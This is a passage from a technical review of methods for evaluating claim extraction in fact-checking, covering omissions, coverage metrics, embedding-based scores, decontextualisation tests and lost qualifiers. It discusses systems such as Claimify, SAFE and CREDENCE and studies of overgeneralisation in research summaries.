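An omission is an error only if the extractor was supposed to keep the information. Claimify's selection stage deliberately drops unverifiable content. For example, given a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, it keeps the development of various styles over time and across regions but drops the remark that they reflect the creativity of Islamic civilisation. The element-level test counts this omission as a true negative. Under the same rules, dropping the 13 stripes from the flag sentence is an error, because the number of stripes is verifiable.

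Claimify's deliberate rule of discarding ambiguous sentences can remove more than it should. One list item in the Copilot answers reads "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project, and the context doesn't show which, so Claimify discards the item. But on either reading, someone announced the winning project on that date, and an extractor could return that claim without mentioning Taniguchi. The coverage test excludes sentences that Claimify found ambiguous, so its recall figure doesn't include losses of this kind.

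Claimify labels the sentences it rejects, so a user can review those decisions and disagree. A list of omissions with reasons is probably more useful than a single coverage score, because a fact-checker and an archivist would count different omissions as errors.

### Comparing the claims with ones people wrote

People can also supply the list $I$ by writing their own claims for the same text. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2025), in *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, built the FEVERFact dataset this way, with about 17,000 claims from 4,400 Wikipedia sentences. Annotators had written the claims years earlier for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but the record of which sentence each claim came from had since been lost. Ullrich and colleagues recovered it by using an NLI model to find the sentence that entailed the most claims in each group. When they checked 89 of the matches by hand, 94% were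 right.

If $G$ is the list of human-written reference claims, their two measures are

$$\text{Focus}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{Faith}(G,a)\qquad\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\text{Faith}(A,g)$$

$\text{Faith}(X,y)$ is a model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the claims in $X$, joined into one text, support the claim $y$. Focus falls when the extractor returns information that the annotators did not write down, and coverage falls when it misses information that they did write down. The harmonic mean of focus and coverage gives a single score.

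The reference claims can be incomplete, so an extractor can score full coverage while missing much of the source. One FEVERFact sentence says that Mother Teresa left Macedonia after eighteen years, moved to Ireland and then moved to India, where she spent most of her life. Its three reference claims are that she lived in Macedonia for eighteen years, that she lived in Ireland, and that she lived most of her life in India. An extractor that returns exactly these claims gets full coverage, although they omit the order of her moves. If it adds "Mother Teresa moved from Ireland to India", its focus score should fall, even though that claim is faithful to the sentence. The annotators were told to write two to five claims per sentence, and their claims contain only about 67% of the words that belong to named entities in the source sentences.

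In the main experiment, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.81 for coverage but only 0.21 for focus. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that Ullrich and colleagues trained on the dataset, scored 0.63 for coverage and 0.58 for focus. The set-up probably exaggerates this trade-off. Each input contained the source sentence and its neighbours but did not mark which one was the source. Mistral could learn from its training data to use the middle sentence, while GPT-4-turbo had only three examples. GPT-4-turbo's claims scored 0.99 for faithfulness to the whole input, so it was probably extracting accurate claims from sentences that the annotators had not covered.

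### Missing conditions and missing connections

For *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators each read all 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers to 14 prompts. They judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete, meaning that a reader would need more context to interpret them correctly. About half of these had lost a condition. For example, according to one answer, the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE's claim included the fall but omitted the condition about demand.

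Besides information missing from individual claims, the annotators looked for facts missing from the whole list. They found an average of 1.24 per answer, compared with about 24.5 extracted claims. The count is low partly because they counted only connections of time, cause or condition between parts of the answer. A program picked out words from the answer that appeared in none of the claims, and the annotators decided whether each omission mattered.

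A list of claims can also lose a connection between ideas while keeping nearly all the source's words. Metropolitansky and Larson found the claims "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" in a list that should have captured the statement that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. Both claims would still be true if music released only oxytocin. This is another reason to compare the source with the whole list instead of checking whether each word appears.

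Liu, Zhang and colleagues then made a reference list of claims for a set of answers chosen because SAFE did badly on them. Annotators completed the incomplete claims and added missing ones, and GPT-4o judged how much of the resulting list each extractor covered. FActScore's extractor covered 60.0%, SAFE 77.5% and VeriFact, which adds a correction step to SAFE, 87.1%. Because of how the answers were chosen, the gap between SAFE and VeriFact is probably smaller on ordinary answers. The choice also helps explain why GPT-4o labelled 56.7% of SAFE's claims incomplete here, when human annotators had found 12.7% in the first sample. When annotators restored the missing context, the fact-checker gave about a quarter of the revised claims a different verdict.

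### Can embeddings do the comparison?

Comparing two lists of claims is difficult because the same information can appear in different words. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings should have similar numbers. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are, and a value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The resulting score, Semantic-F1, matches each claim with its closest counterpart in the other list:

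$$P=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{g\in G}\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf g)\qquad R=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf g,\mathbf a)$$

$$\text{Semantic-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ corresponds to precision and $R$ to recall. Semantic-F1 is meant to give credit for paraphrases, which measures based on shared words handle poorly. One reference claim is "She has been a member of the Riksdag since 1998", and the extracted claim names the politician, Karin Enström, instead of using "she". Tran and colleagues report a Semantic-F1 of 0.91 for this pair and a word-overlap score of zero. The zero is hard to explain because the two sentences share seven words, so the comparison may make word overlap look worse than it is.

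A more serious problem is that embeddings mostly reflect what a sentence is about, and a small change in wording can reverse a claim without changing its topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) adds the risks of swapped subjects and objects and of modifiers attached to the wrong noun.

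The grant example used a different embedding model from CREDENCE's, so its figures don't apply directly to CREDENCE. But CREDENCE's own model has a similar problem. Tran and colleagues note that "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can reach a similarity of about 0.94, although neither implies the other. None of these examples changes a number, but similarity would probably also stay high if "4 mmHg" became "14 mmHg" in an otherwise identical sentence.

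High similarity between related claims also hides omissions. Suppose the six elements of the blood pressure sentence are the reference claims, and an extractor returns only four of them, word for word. Each missing claim still has a closest match among those four, and because all the claims concern the same trial, the similarity might be 0.8. Then $R$ is $(4\times1+2\times0.8)/6$, or 0.93, although the true coverage is 0.67.

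A simple sentence splitter scored about 0.81 on Semantic-F1, an embedding-based metric, on all three of CREDENCE's benchmarks, even though more than half of its output still contained several assertions. On the news benchmark, it scored 0.814, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash without corrections (0.811), though the reference claims there came from a set of rules rather than from people. In a small study where people compared pairs of outputs, Semantic-F1 agreed with the majority in 45 of 82 cases and word overlap in 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Semantic-F1 may be useful for spotting badly broken output, but a high score is weak evidence that the claims preserve the meaning of the source or cover all of it.

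### Cheaper checks for names, numbers and completeness

Some checks need neither human-written claims nor a list of elements. CREDENCE's entity preservation rate (EPR) is the share of names and figures in the source sentence $S$ that appear in at least one claim:

$$\text{EPR}=\frac{\left|E(S)\cap\bigcup_{a\in A}E(a)\right|}{|E(S)|}$$

$E$ uses pattern matching to find dates, times, numbers, percentages and sums of money, and a standard language-processing tool to find people, organisations and places. Across four models, without corrections, the rate was between 0.94 and 1.00 on social-media-style and Wikipedia sentences. It fell as low as 0.82 on news, probably because news sentences contain more names and figures.

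The check is fast and catches some important errors. In the blood pressure example, the list of three claims keeps the numbers 12, 212 and 4 but loses 70, so its rate would be 75%, and looking for the missing number in the source leads directly to the missing exception. Leaving out "mild hypertension" does not lower the rate, because the phrase is neither a name nor a figure. The check also ignores how the names and figures are related, so "Over 12 weeks, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in 212 adults over 70" scores 100% even though it contradicts the source.

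Tran and colleagues show the same limit with two outputs of FActScore's prompt. One dropped "1,000" from "1,000 years", which the EPR would detect. The other turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of what they believed, which the EPR would miss because every name and number was intact. CREDENCE separately checks for such changes, using a list of 27 reporting verbs. The EPR can also be too strict, since it counts an entity as lost if the claim refers to it in a different form.

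*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) reverses the entailment test by checking whether the extracted claims, joined together, entail the source text. A small classifier estimates the probability that they do, and that probability is the completeness score. Huang trained the classifier on Wikipedia summaries that a language model had split into claims. Complete lists of claims served as positive examples, and lists with some claims removed served as negative ones.

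Huang's completeness score directly targets omission, but it is the probability that nothing is missing, not the share of the content that is present. A perfect classifier would give a list with four of the six blood pressure elements the same score as a list with one. On Huang's benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 95.7% and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 24.4%. The benchmark texts average only about 1.5 claims each, so many need no splitting, and 95.7% is not a good guide to performance on longer sentences. A copy of the source would also score well, so Huang pairs completeness with a measure of how many distinct claims the list contains. That measure is zero when the list has only one claim.

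*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether an output depends on a chosen fact in the source, instead of judging the output's content directly. It was designed for summaries, but the idea would apply to claims as well. The evaluator changes the fact in the source and leaves the output alone. A language model then calculates how probable the output is given each version of the source. For example, the evaluator could change the blood pressure sentence to say that the drug worked equally well in patients over 70. If the list of claims is about equally probable given either version, it doesn't depend on that fact and has probably left it out. The method distinguished omitted facts from included ones with four open-weight models, but its results also varied with the wording of the source. Someone still has to choose which facts to test.

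### Whole documents

The tests so far mostly use single sentences or chatbot answers, where an extractor can consider every sentence. In a long document, it has to choose which sentences are worth extracting, and that choice can matter more than anything else. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, studied the filings that companies publish before they first sell shares to the public. Three annotators read each of 50 filings and marked forward-looking claims, such as plans to enter new markets. The reference set was the 5,066 claims that at least two annotators marked.

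Ten language models then searched the full filings. They only had to return the identifiers of the relevant sentences, so rewriting errors can't explain the results. Recall ranged from 17.7% to 82.9%, and precision was below 18% for every model. Gemma 4 31B had the best recall, but it returned roughly five passages for every claim the annotators had marked. Some of the extra passages may be reasonable, since people disagree about what counts as a forward-looking claim and the reference left out anything that only one annotator had marked. Such disagreement is less likely to explain the missed claims, because more than one annotator had marked each of them.

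The omissions also varied by topic. Gemma found 92% of the claims about market opportunities but only 58% of those about governance, leadership and company culture, and the second category had the lowest recall for nine of the ten models. Someone who read only the extracted claims would get a picture of the company that overemphasized its commercial prospects. This imbalance isn't visible in an overall recall figure, so it makes sense to report coverage by topic as well, as Kannan and colleagues do.

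Listing every element of a long document takes a lot of work, and many elements don't matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) therefore ranks the sentences in hospital records by importance and checks only the highest-ranked ones. For each of 25 hospital admissions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short summary and then judged whether the summary covered each of the top 100 sentences. It labelled 50% of the sentences as directly covered, 25% as indirectly related and 25% as absent. The absent sentences need review before they can be counted as errors, because a short summary has to leave things out.

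The ranking makes the task manageable, but the result depends on what counts as important. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given written grading rules reached 0.66, although the models and details differed from those in the first test. Anyone who wants the exception for patients over 70 to count more than the length of the trial should therefore write down the reasons before scoring the claims.

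## Testing whether a claim keeps its meaning outside its context

The usual definition of decontextualisation comes from Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*. (The term is slightly older: according to *Get the gist?* (2023), Parikh and colleagues introduced it in 2020.) A rewritten sentence is a valid decontextualisation if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret it with no context at all.
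2. It is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its context.

For example, a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the football World Cup says that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. Replacing "their" with the team's name makes the sentence understandable, but "best result" could then refer to any competition the team has entered, so the rewritten version also adds "in the FIFA World Cup". This second edit is easier to forget because the sentence looks complete without it.

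The definition doesn't require a rewritten sentence to keep what the original only implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the same sentence implies that it hasn't, but the rewritten version doesn't have to. The definition also assumes that the time and place of reading stay the same, so "thus far" can remain. This is risky for stored claims, because someone who reads "thus far" five years later may think it covers those five years too.

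Choi and colleagues had annotators rewrite Wikipedia sentences to make sense without their context. In the training data, 31% of the sentences could already stand alone, 60% needed editing, and the annotators judged the other 9% too hard to decontextualise with small edits. Other kinds of text would probably give worse figures, since news and literary texts were much harder than Wikipedia in a pilot. Within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles were harder than those on popular history. Annotators also disagreed about which sentences could be rewritten. Some judged that a sentence about the death of Castor could not be, while two others thought it was enough to add "In Greek mythology" at the start.

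### A clear claim with the wrong meaning

Metropolitansky and Larson give an example that meets the first condition but not the second. Their source sentence describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which the host Jane Doe's free-market views clash with "John Smith's support for government regulations". An extractor returns the claim "John Smith supports government regulations." The claim has no pronouns or vague references, so most readers would accept it as complete. But a fact-checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though that evidence doesn't contradict the source sentence.

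The paper's second example is a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. A strict reader would reject the claim because it doesn't name the court. The omission is harmless for a fact-checker, since the claim can only refer to the US Supreme Court's decision in Bush v. Gore.

A check for unresolved references, such as the one Liu and colleagues used to evaluate TriQua, could get both examples wrong. The John Smith claim has no unresolved references, so it passes. The claim about the court fails if the source names the court anywhere. Such a check catches unresolved pronouns well, but it mainly tests whether a claim is understandable and is much less useful for detecting changes in meaning.

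### Comparing verdicts with and without the context

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose to measure what the missing context does to the fact-check. They count it as a problem only if adding it would change the result. Their test has three steps:

1. A language model takes a claim, $C$, and writes $C_{\max}$, a version with as much of the context as possible, or reports that there is nothing to add. $C_{\max}$ must entail $C$. For the John Smith claim, $C_{\max}$ might add that he spoke in the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles.
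2. The system searches for evidence on each version separately. This produces two sets of evidence, $E_C$ and $E_{\max}$.
3. A verifier decides whether each set supports its own version of the claim. If $E_C$ supports $C$, the verifier also checks whether $E_C$ supports $C_{\max}$. Otherwise there is no need, because evidence that doesn't establish the shorter claim can't establish the longer one.

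There is rarely a single correct $C_{\max}$, but Metropolitansky and Larson argue that adding all the context is less subjective than deciding how much is enough. The test has seven possible outcomes:

| Outcome | $E_C$ supports $C$ | $E_{\max}$ supports $C_{\max}$ | $E_C$ supports $C_{\max}$ | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $C$ is already $C_{\max}$ | – | – | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
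| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Not if the reasons for the verdict matter |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | Not checked | No |
| 7 | No | No | Not checked | Yes |

Outcome 4 is not a mistake, even though the two versions get different verdicts, because the evidence found with the shorter claim supports both. The extra context only made the search worse. In outcomes 5 and 6, the verdicts also conflict, but the evidence doesn't resolve the conflict in the shorter claim's favour.

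The John Smith claim would end in outcome 6 if the search for $C_{\max}$ found the podcast. If it didn't, neither version would have support, and the claim would end in outcome 7, which counts as acceptable. "Not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the search found nothing useful, so a badly decontextualised claim can pass because its subject is obscure. The example also may not satisfy the rule that $C_{\max}$ must entail $C$. Someone who defends regulation in a discussion of electric vehicles may well oppose it elsewhere, and the problem arises because the verifier reads the short claim broadly.

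Because the test concerns verdicts, it can also pass claims that would mislead a reader. Suppose an extractor reduces the blood pressure sentence to "The drug lowered systolic pressure". A search would probably find the trial report, which supports both this claim and the full version, which specifies the 12 weeks, the 212 adults and the average fall of 4 mmHg. That is outcome 2, but someone who sees only the short claim doesn't know how large the effect was or who took the drug.

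### Why the extractors score so close together

Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to claims that four extractors had produced from the Copilot answers. They used GPT-4o to write the $C_{\max}$ versions and judge the evidence. They searched for evidence using Google, with five successive queries per claim, and Bing, with one. The first seven numeric columns show the percentage of claims with each outcome for the Google searches.

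| Extractor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Acceptable (Google) | Acceptable (Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 16.3 | 47.6 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 80.6% | 80.5% |
| DnD | 12.9 | 48.2 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 11.2 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| VeriScore | 13.2 | 50.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 10.4 | 51.2 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 10.7 | 78.2% | 78.7% |

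Claimify's lead with Google is statistically significant but only about two percentage points. With Bing, its lead over VeriScore is not significant.

The gap is probably small mainly because most missing context doesn't affect the verdict. For each of the four extractors, 84% to 90% of claims lacked something that $C_{\max}$ added, but 75% to 77% of those incomplete claims had an acceptable outcome anyway. Adding the missing context therefore helps with only about a quarter of incomplete claims. Claimify produced 5.9 percentage points more complete claims than SAFE, which should raise its score by only about 1.4 points.

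The choice of extractors also narrows the range of scores, because all four rewrite claims to stand alone and all four used GPT-4o. An extractor that leaves pronouns in place, as FActScore's does, would probably have scored much lower and made the differences easier to interpret.

Some failures probably come from the search rather than the extractor. In outcome 6, the evidence for $C_{\max}$ must also support $C$, because $C_{\max}$ entails $C$. The search for $C$ didn't find that evidence, perhaps because the claim lacked context or by chance. Chance failures would affect every extractor about equally and hide some of the real differences between them. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed Claimify's disambiguation stage, it scored 80.9% with Bing, which was not significantly different from the full system's 80.5%. Either unresolved ambiguity rarely changes a verdict, or the test is too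 noisy to detect the effect.

### The right verdict about the wrong Miller

A fact-checker can also reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson adapt an example from the DnDScore paper, in which a source describes Miller as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". The extractor returns "Miller has been described as an architect." A search for this claim might find John Miller, who designs buildings, while a search for the full sentence finds Stephen Miller, Trump's policy adviser. Both versions have support, so the verdicts agree, but the evidence about John Miller doesn't support the full sentence, so this is outcome 3.

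Between 8% and 10% of the claims ended in outcome 3 with Google. Many of these probably don't involve mistaken identity, because the evidence can be about the right person but lack a detail that $C_{\max}$ added. Metropolitansky and Larson's scores count all of them as failures. If only the verdict mattered, Claimify would score 88.5%, VeriScore 88.1%, SAFE 87.4% and DnD 87.0%, so most of Claimify's lead over VeriScore would disappear. Counting them as failures still seems right for a system that shows its evidence, since a user who follows the link would find a page about a different man.

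### How much context to add

The obvious way to fix the Miller claim is to say which Miller it means, but the evidence must then confirm every added detail. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The name alone could lead the verifier to evidence about someone else, so they add "the Swedish footballer". An extractor could also add her date of birth and her club, which would identify her beyond doubt. But few documents about her give her date of birth, and the rest would no longer fully support the claim.

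They propose the "molecular fact" as a compromise. It must be clear enough to identify its subject and otherwise add as little as possible. If $M$ is the set of rewrites that make the claim clear, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite $m$, the best choice is

$$m^*=\underset{m\in M}{\arg\max}\;|\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Under this formula, the extractor should choose the clear version of a claim that the most documents would support. For Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys" because more documents are likely to support it. An extractor can't count these documents in practice, so the formula can only guide its choice of details.

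Gunjal and Durrett also measured how much harm extra context can do. They split ChatGPT answers from Factcheck-Bench into claims and decontextualised each claim once with a simple prompt and once with SAFE's more restrictive one. Some of the rewritten claims contained an added fact from the same answer. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, so it also included the fact that the album is a compilation. For each such claim, a language model wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out the added fact. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one, the added fact had caused a correct claim to fail verification.

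This happened to 13.4% of all claims with the simple prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's prompt. Gunjal and Durrett read the affected claims and agreed that 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from SAFE's did contain too much, which is about 9.7% and 1.7% of all claims. If such errors were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have a 78% chance of containing at least one with the simple prompt and a 23% chance with SAFE's. These figures show how many claims are vulnerable, not how often a real search would cause the error, because the articles omitted the detail on purpose. A real article about the album would probably mention that it is a compilation.

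DnDScore gives the verifier both a short claim and a longer, decontextualised version, so the claim can stay short without being unclear. The verifier judges the short claim and uses the longer version to understand it. In the Tarantino example, the longer version shows that "He was a director" refers to Quentin Tarantino, so the verifier can accept the claim even though the longer version gives the wrong decade. The score will reflect the error about the 1930s only if it also appears in a separate claim. If the longer version names the wrong person, the verifier will judge the claim as if it were about that person.

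### Context the source does not contain

The details in Gunjal and Durrett's experiment all came from the source text, but an extractor can also add context that the source never gave. Their own method, which uses two prompts, carries some risk of this. In the first prompt, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the main subject of a claim and uses what it learned in training to judge whether several people or things share that name. More than one person is called Charles Osgood, for example, so it picks a type of detail that distinguishes them, such as profession or year of birth. It finds no ambiguity in "Julius Robert Oppenheimer". In the second prompt, it adds the chosen detail to the claim, with the original answer supplied as context.

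Outside knowledge is useful in the first step, because a text about one Charles Osgood will rarely mention that there are others. It is risky in the second step, because if the answer doesn't give Osgood's profession, the model may supply it from memory and choose the wrong man. Metropolitansky and Larson make this objection, and add that the method forces the model to resolve every such ambiguity, whereas Claimify can reject the sentence. The method also assumes that only one name in the claim is ambiguous. It wouldn't necessarily help with the John Smith claim, where identifying John Smith doesn't reveal what he wants to regulate.

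Newer models still sometimes add context that isn't in the source. Liu and colleagues found this in 2026 when they inspected VeriScore's claims by hand, though they don't report how often it happened. VeriScore had the best decontextualisation scores in their comparison, but those scores come from a check for unresolved references, which wouldn't detect an invented date or place.

The $C_{\max}$ test can also miss invented details. The model builds $C_{\max}$ from the claim and must keep everything the claim asserts, so an invented detail will normally appear in both. In the earlier example of "NASA's Curiosity rover", both the claim and $C_{\max}$ would mention NASA even though the source didn't. A decontextualisation score is therefore hard to interpret without an entailment rate for the same claims.

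Claimify puts square brackets around inferred words, which makes them easier to inspect. This is useful because inferred information is less reliable than the rest of the claim, as Metropolitansky and Larson note. Suppose an extractor returned "John Smith supports government regulations [of electric vehicles]". The brackets would prompt a reviewer to check the addition, and the only support for it in the source is that the podcast episode was about electric vehicles. Smith may have supported broader regulations. A reviewer could also verify the claim with and without the bracketed words to see whether the verdict depends on them.

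However, the reliability of the brackets depends on the model that places them. The model may treat an inference as part of the sentence and leave it unmarked. Claimify may also omit brackets around an interpretation it settled in its disambiguation stage, because that interpretation is already in the rewritten sentence when the last stage begins.

Sometimes the source text lacks the context a claim needs. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" needs a time period, but many texts don't give one. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify may not flag such a sentence, because no phrase in it has two meanings. They also point out that rejecting every sentence without a date would make claim extraction much less useful. To preserve meaning, the extractor should leave the claim vague, since adding a guessed year would change the claim.

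### Does decontextualising help the verifier?

In the DecMetrics paper, Huang doubts that adding missing context to a claim helps much, because verifiers can often infer that context, particularly when the evidence makes it clear. Replacing "he" with "Lanny Flaherty" may make a claim easier to read without making it easier to check. Rewriting can also introduce errors, and Huang cites Tang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that these errors can make fact-checking worse. Huang didn't test the argument directly.

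The argument is most convincing when the verifier already has the right document, as in Huang's fact-checking experiments. If the document is a biography of Lanny Flaherty, the verifier can easily work out who "he" is. But a system that has to search the web can't tell from "He was born in 1949" whom to search for.

Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, tested whether rewriting sentences to make sense out of context helps in finding evidence. Their system generates questions about the potentially ambiguous parts of a sentence, answers them from the whole document, and uses the answers to rewrite the sentence. For example, it expands "Bird" to "California scooter sharing start-up Bird". The rewritten sentences improved the precision of evidence retrieval by an average of 1.08 points over the originals. This is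 a small gain, and better retrieval doesn't always change the verdict. The gain might be larger for short claims full of pronouns, since the originals were whole sentences, many of which probably contained enough names to search for.

Metropolitansky and Larson's results provide further evidence, though they designed their test for another purpose. In 4.5% to 5.9% of cases, searching Google with the longer version of a claim turned up support that a search with the shorter version had missed. In 5.3% to 6.2% of cases, the search with the shorter version found evidence that supported both versions, while the search with the longer version failed. Adding all the available context therefore hurt the search about as often as it helped. But the shorter claims had already been through an extractor that tries to replace pronouns and vague references, so this is evidence against adding further detail,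 not against naming the subject.

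## Lost qualifiers and over-generalisation

When an extractor drops a word such as "may", "most" or "if", the claim can go further than its source, even if it names the right drug, person and place. The sentence the word was in determines whether the entailment test should catch the loss. Natural logic, which works directly on the wording of sentences, gives a rule for many of these cases.

### Which deletions are safe

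Deleting a modifier makes a phrase more general. "Patients" covers more people than "patients over 70", for example. A position in a sentence is upward-entailing if making the phrase there more general never turns a true sentence into a false one. It is downward-entailing if making the phrase more specific never does. If everything in $A$ is also in $B$, $f$ is the rest of the sentence and $\models$ means "entails", then

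$$\text{upward: } f(A)\models f(B)\qquad\qquad\text{downward: } f(B)\models f(A)$$

Plain positive statements are usually upward-entailing, which means they stay true when a term is made more general. "The drug lowered pressure in adults" therefore entails "The drug lowered pressure". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The drug had no effect" entails "The drug had no effect in patients over 70", but not the other way round. An extractor that always cuts the final phrase would get the positive sentence right but overgeneralise the negative one.

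Quantifiers such as "every" and "most" also affect the direction, and the subject of a sentence can differ from its predicate:

| Source | After the deletion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients over 70 improved | Some patients improved | Yes |
| No patients over 70 improved | No patients improved | No |
| Every patient over 70 improved | Every patient improved | No |
| Every patient improved within a week | Every patient improved | Yes |
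| Most patients over 70 improved | Most patients improved | No |
| Few patients improved within a week | Few patients improved | No |
| Exactly ten patients over 70 improved | Exactly ten patients improved | No |

As with "exactly ten", dropping a qualifier from an average or total can produce a claim that the source doesn't support. An average fall of 4 mmHg in adults with mild hypertension doesn't entail the same average fall in all adults. The French population figure in Liu and colleagues' example also becomes a different statistic if the extractor drops "excluding overseas departments".

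An extractor can also change the quantifier, which is safe from "most" to "some" but not the other way round. *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures, treats words such as "all", "only" and "highest" strictly, because one counterexample can refute a claim that uses them. It judges claims with softer words, such as "usually" and "slightly", by the main trend in the data. By that standard, an extractor that turns "usually" into "always" makes the claim much easier to refute.

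Some modifiers are unsafe to delete even in a plain positive sentence. "Alleged" and "planned" don't pick out a smaller group of frauds or mergers, because an alleged fraud may not be a fraud and a planned merger may never happen.

A deletion can also mislead even when the source entails the shortened claim, as when an extractor reduces the trial sentence to "The drug lowered systolic pressure". The entailment test can detect only deletions that make a claim stronger than its source, so detecting the others requires a coverage test.

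### Hedges, attribution, conditions, causes and time

A hedge is a word such as "may", "suggests" or "appears" that shows a writer is less than certain. "The drug may cause headaches" doesn't entail "The drug causes headaches", so a strict judge should reject a claim that drops the hedge. Testing for entailment is a weak way to catch added hedges. If the drug does cause headaches, it is also true that it may cause them, so a claim with an unwarranted "may" can pass.

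As in the example of California's senate, the verb decides whether an extractor can safely drop an attribution. If a source says that someone "showed" or "discovered" something, the claim itself follows, but it doesn't follow from "argued", "believed" or "reported". Negation makes these sentences especially easy to misread. An extractor that drops the attribution but keeps the negation turns "The authors found no evidence that the drug causes cancer" into "The drug does not cause cancer", which doesn't follow because the study may have been too small to find any evidence.

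Deleting all or part of a condition can make a true claim false, as when "The drug is safe if taken with food" becomes "The drug is safe". Or suppose a leaflet warns that a drug causes bleeding and nausea if the patient is over 70 and takes aspirin. Deleting "and takes aspirin" extends the warning to everyone over 70, though it may not apply to all of them. But deleting "bleeding and" keeps the warning true, because a drug that causes both causes nausea.

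Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove a causal link, and the remaining claims can still pass the entailment test. An extractor can also turn "was associated with" into "caused", a stronger claim that the source does not entail.

Dates follow the same rules as other modifiers. Dropping the year is safe in the sentence about Alice and Team B, but "The company made no profit in 2024" doesn't entail "The company made no profit". Changing the tense is often riskier. "The recommended dose was 50 mg in 2015" doesn't support "The recommended dose is 50 mg", and a patient who relied on the second claim could take the wrong dose.

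### Why generic sentences are hard to judge

Many over-generalised claims are generics, which are statements about a category with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how much of it they cover. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, give the example "birds can fly", which people accept as true even though penguins can't. Generics therefore don't fit the upward and downward rules, because "birds can fly" doesn't entail "penguins can fly" or "animals can fly".

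"The drug lowers blood pressure" has at least two reasonable readings. It could mean that the drug lowers blood pressure in some cases, which the trial sentence supports, or that it generally does so in the people who would take it, which one 12-week trial in adults with mild hypertension can't establish. Two careful annotators could therefore give opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

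In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo, Allaway and colleagues (2025) found that about 20% of the generics they analysed express weak generalisations, and that generics depend more on context than sentences with explicit quantifiers do. This is a particular problem for claim extraction, which removes the context.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpret scientific generics. Laypeople judged the findings more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the chatbots rated them higher still. A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may therefore intend a narrower claim than the one a language model infers.

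The simplest solution is to avoid generic claims. "In one 12-week trial, the drug lowered systolic pressure in adults with mild hypertension" is longer, but a judge can decide whether it follows from the source.

### Over-generalisation in summaries of research

The largest study of this problem, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. It tested four older models, chosen in January 2024, and six newer ones in March 2025. The models produced 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

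Two researchers coded whether the results in each text contained at least one of three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A generic conclusion describes a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense conclusion reports a past result as if it still holds.
- An action-guiding conclusion recommends something, such as a treatment or a policy.

They called a text with any of these "generalized" and the rest "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with their coding (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). An over-generalisation is a generalized conclusion in a summary whose source had none.

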